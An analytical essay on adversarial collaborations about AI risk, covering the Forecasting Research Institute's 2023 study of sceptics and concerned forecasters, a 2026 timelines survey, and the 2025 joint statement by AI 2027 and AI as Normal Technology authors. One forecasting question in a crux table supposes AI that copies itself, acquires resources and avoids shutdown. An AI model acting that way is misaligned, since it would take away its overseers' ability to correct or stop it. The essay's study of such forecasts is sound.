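Nobody seems to have revised a published AI model in quite this way, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has tried adversarial collaboration on disagreements about the risk itself. Its first attempt to get AI experts and superforecasters to persuade each other was a tournament in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not materially move either side. Some readers suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

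The project recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the domain experts in the concerned group. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

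Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each of them had a call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

| Medians | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
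| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

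The groups nearly agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive this century and whether AI would eventually do severe harm. They disagreed about how soon AI would become powerful enough to threaten everyone. A collaboration that asked only about 2100 would have missed this disagreement, so people working on a model should compare their forecasts for several dates and outcomes before they choose which parameter to debate.

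Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end, each group could summarise most of the other's best arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned view left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics' own favourite argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Building one model together would have forced both groups to write down both chains of steps.

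The concerned group's median fell, but mostly not because of the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them, which gives p = 0.031 on a sign test. However, three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Counting those three as one revision leaves four, and p rises to 0.125. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typo.

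### The questions that were supposed to move them

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four questions about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and what their estimate of the risk would be if it were. This selection includes the questions that mattered most to each side, with group medians.

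| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators such as METR find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimates have halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median risk of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
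| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause human extinction to exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group learned most from the one about whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Such questions are poor tests for revising a model because they reintroduce the herding that kept the measured speed of light too low. The two sides should instead choose questions about chips, algorithms or the behaviour of AI systems.

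The first question in the table was among the best at reducing disagreement. It was expected to close about 5% of the gap, and the calculation shows how little that means. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9% (both names are pseudonyms). If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so their gap would widen to 30.3 percentage points. If evaluators didn't find them, Blake would hardly move and Yael would drop to 19.4%, for a gap of 19.2 points. Blake gave a 15% chance of yes and Yael gave 31.5%. The study combined these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then

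0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is about one point less than the original 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which is how they got a reduction of about 5%.

Even that small reduction depends on whose probability we use. The expected gap shrinks by nearly two points if we use Blake's 15%, but not at all if we use Yael's 31.5%, because a consistent forecaster expects no change on average. The predicted agreement therefore reflects only Blake's expectation that events will reassure Yael.

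No question could have moved the sceptics much in expectation either, because under Carlsmith's limit someone at 0.1% has at most a 10% chance of rising to 1%. The study also didn't measure how people would respond if several questions came out the same way, which could matter much more than the result of any one question.

### Whether they moved as they predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute says most of the questions will resolve in 2030. The mathematics question has probably resolved early, since Todd reports that AI has already solved a Millennium Prize problem. If so, both groups underestimated AI, but the answer should have changed their risk estimates little. The median sceptic expected to go from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group expected to be slightly less worried after a yes than after a no. Someone would have to ask the same 22 people again to find out whether their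 estimates moved this way.

The study itself provides early evidence that people don't always know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet within two months, one of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk.

Their predictions also depended on how long they thought about each question. One question asked whether AI would cause two separate disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected to put the existential risk at 37% if this happened. After about an hour on a similar question, the figure was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. With more thought, the group expected such disasters to lower its estimate instead of raising it, perhaps because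 a disaster might provoke a strong response. People revising a model should spend at least an hour on each finding that they say would change their minds, and both sides should spend the same amount of time.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since measured changes of view on a larger panel, though it didn't report on the 2023 groups separately. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports its April and May survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as they do to employ. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median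 year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Panellists also rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved without any adversarial collaboration. The individual revisions were more balanced than the averages suggest. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% (about 40 people) raised their rating by more than one point and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than one, a difference with a p-value of about 0.2. These ratings don't settle the question the sceptics cared about most, because a superforecaster can expect AI to have an enormous impact without expecting it to kill everyone.

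### A looser form: the 2025 joint statement

In November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors joined Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in publishing a list of eleven things they agreed on. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* had argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the project grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where people from both sides tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote a first draft, and the others edited it until it represented their views.

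The first five points are about how AI will develop. For example, everyone thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They all thought "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything top humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. The other six are mostly about policy, including independent audits, keeping AI away from critical systems, and watching for companies that try to automate AI research in secret.

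The statement's most useful result for modellers is that high benchmark scores won't settle the dispute, since both sides expect them. The sides disagree about how much high scores reveal about performance in real work. AI 2027 treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think high scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do a job, and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both sides could therefore work together to revise the link between benchmark scores and real work, each proposing evidence that would strengthen it and evidence that would weaken it.

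The joint statement doesn't settle what happens once AI can do AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls its biggest disagreement with the other side "paradigmatic", because it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan think the need for real-world data and testing will limit such a loop. They come close to naming a finding that would change their minds when they write that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but they don't say what would count as achieving it. The joint statement says that partly automated research will accelerate progress "but not dramatically so", and gives no number. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at twice the historical rate, but neither side had said in advance whether that would count as dramatic.

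The two sides' agreement that strong AGI is unlikely before 2029 may not have lasted. Their statement appeared when the AI 2027 authors had moved their dates later, with medians for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland then shortened their timelines in 2026. After their November forecast, at least some of the AI 2027 authors would probably no longer sign a statement with that claim. Neither side had persuaded the other on this point, and they agreed partly because of when they wrote the statement.

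### Limits of the method

People who have tried adversarial collaboration report mixed effects on their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those surveyed said that they or their opponent had updated, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory held. Learning this would be a good result for a model, because a parameter can take one value before a threshold and another after it.

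A failure to agree is harder to interpret. One commenter on the 2023 study argued that a complicated argument that doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to trust. The commenter added that believers in AI risk have more to lose by changing their minds, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. The first point is partly persuasive, but superforecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress, so their resistance is an unreliable test of the argument. A simpler explanation for the continued disagreement is that discussion gave neither group much new evidence.

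Both groups were also small, and the organisers picked people for how much they disagreed, so the medians are weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe. Large projects are hard to arrange. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* points out that both sides have to want one, and that a decade-long debate needs a long, funded programme rather than one or two experiments. AI may make these projects easier to run, and Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, have already used it to help with an adversarial collaboration.

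Compromise can also weaken the tests. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that an experiment may test something peripheral if every theory has to make a prediction about it. Two sides revising a timeline model could likewise spend weeks on a parameter that matters to neither, simply because it is the only one they can discuss calmly. Choosing parameters by the size of their effect on the model's output would prevent this.

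Compromising on the answer itself is worse, because the result depends on how the sides' figures are averaged. In the two-parameter example, averaging the sides' growth rates gives 96 months, while averaging their dates gives 102. The choice matters far more for the 2023 groups, where the ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10% but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. If each side has exaggerated in its own direction, the exaggerations may not be equal, so there is no particular reason to think either average is right. Publishing both versions of the model is better, because readers can see which assumption produces the difference.

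Averaging the two sides' estimates doesn't remove the error if both are wrong in the same direction. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. METR had measured 1.5 hours when the survey began, so reaching 3.5 would take a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months after that, it would reach about 6.6 hours by the end of the year. An adversarial collaboration between these experts and superforecasters would have skipped the question because their forecasts were so close. The arbiter should therefore reserve some of the review for parameters on which both sides agree, and ask outsiders to propose revisions to them in both directions.
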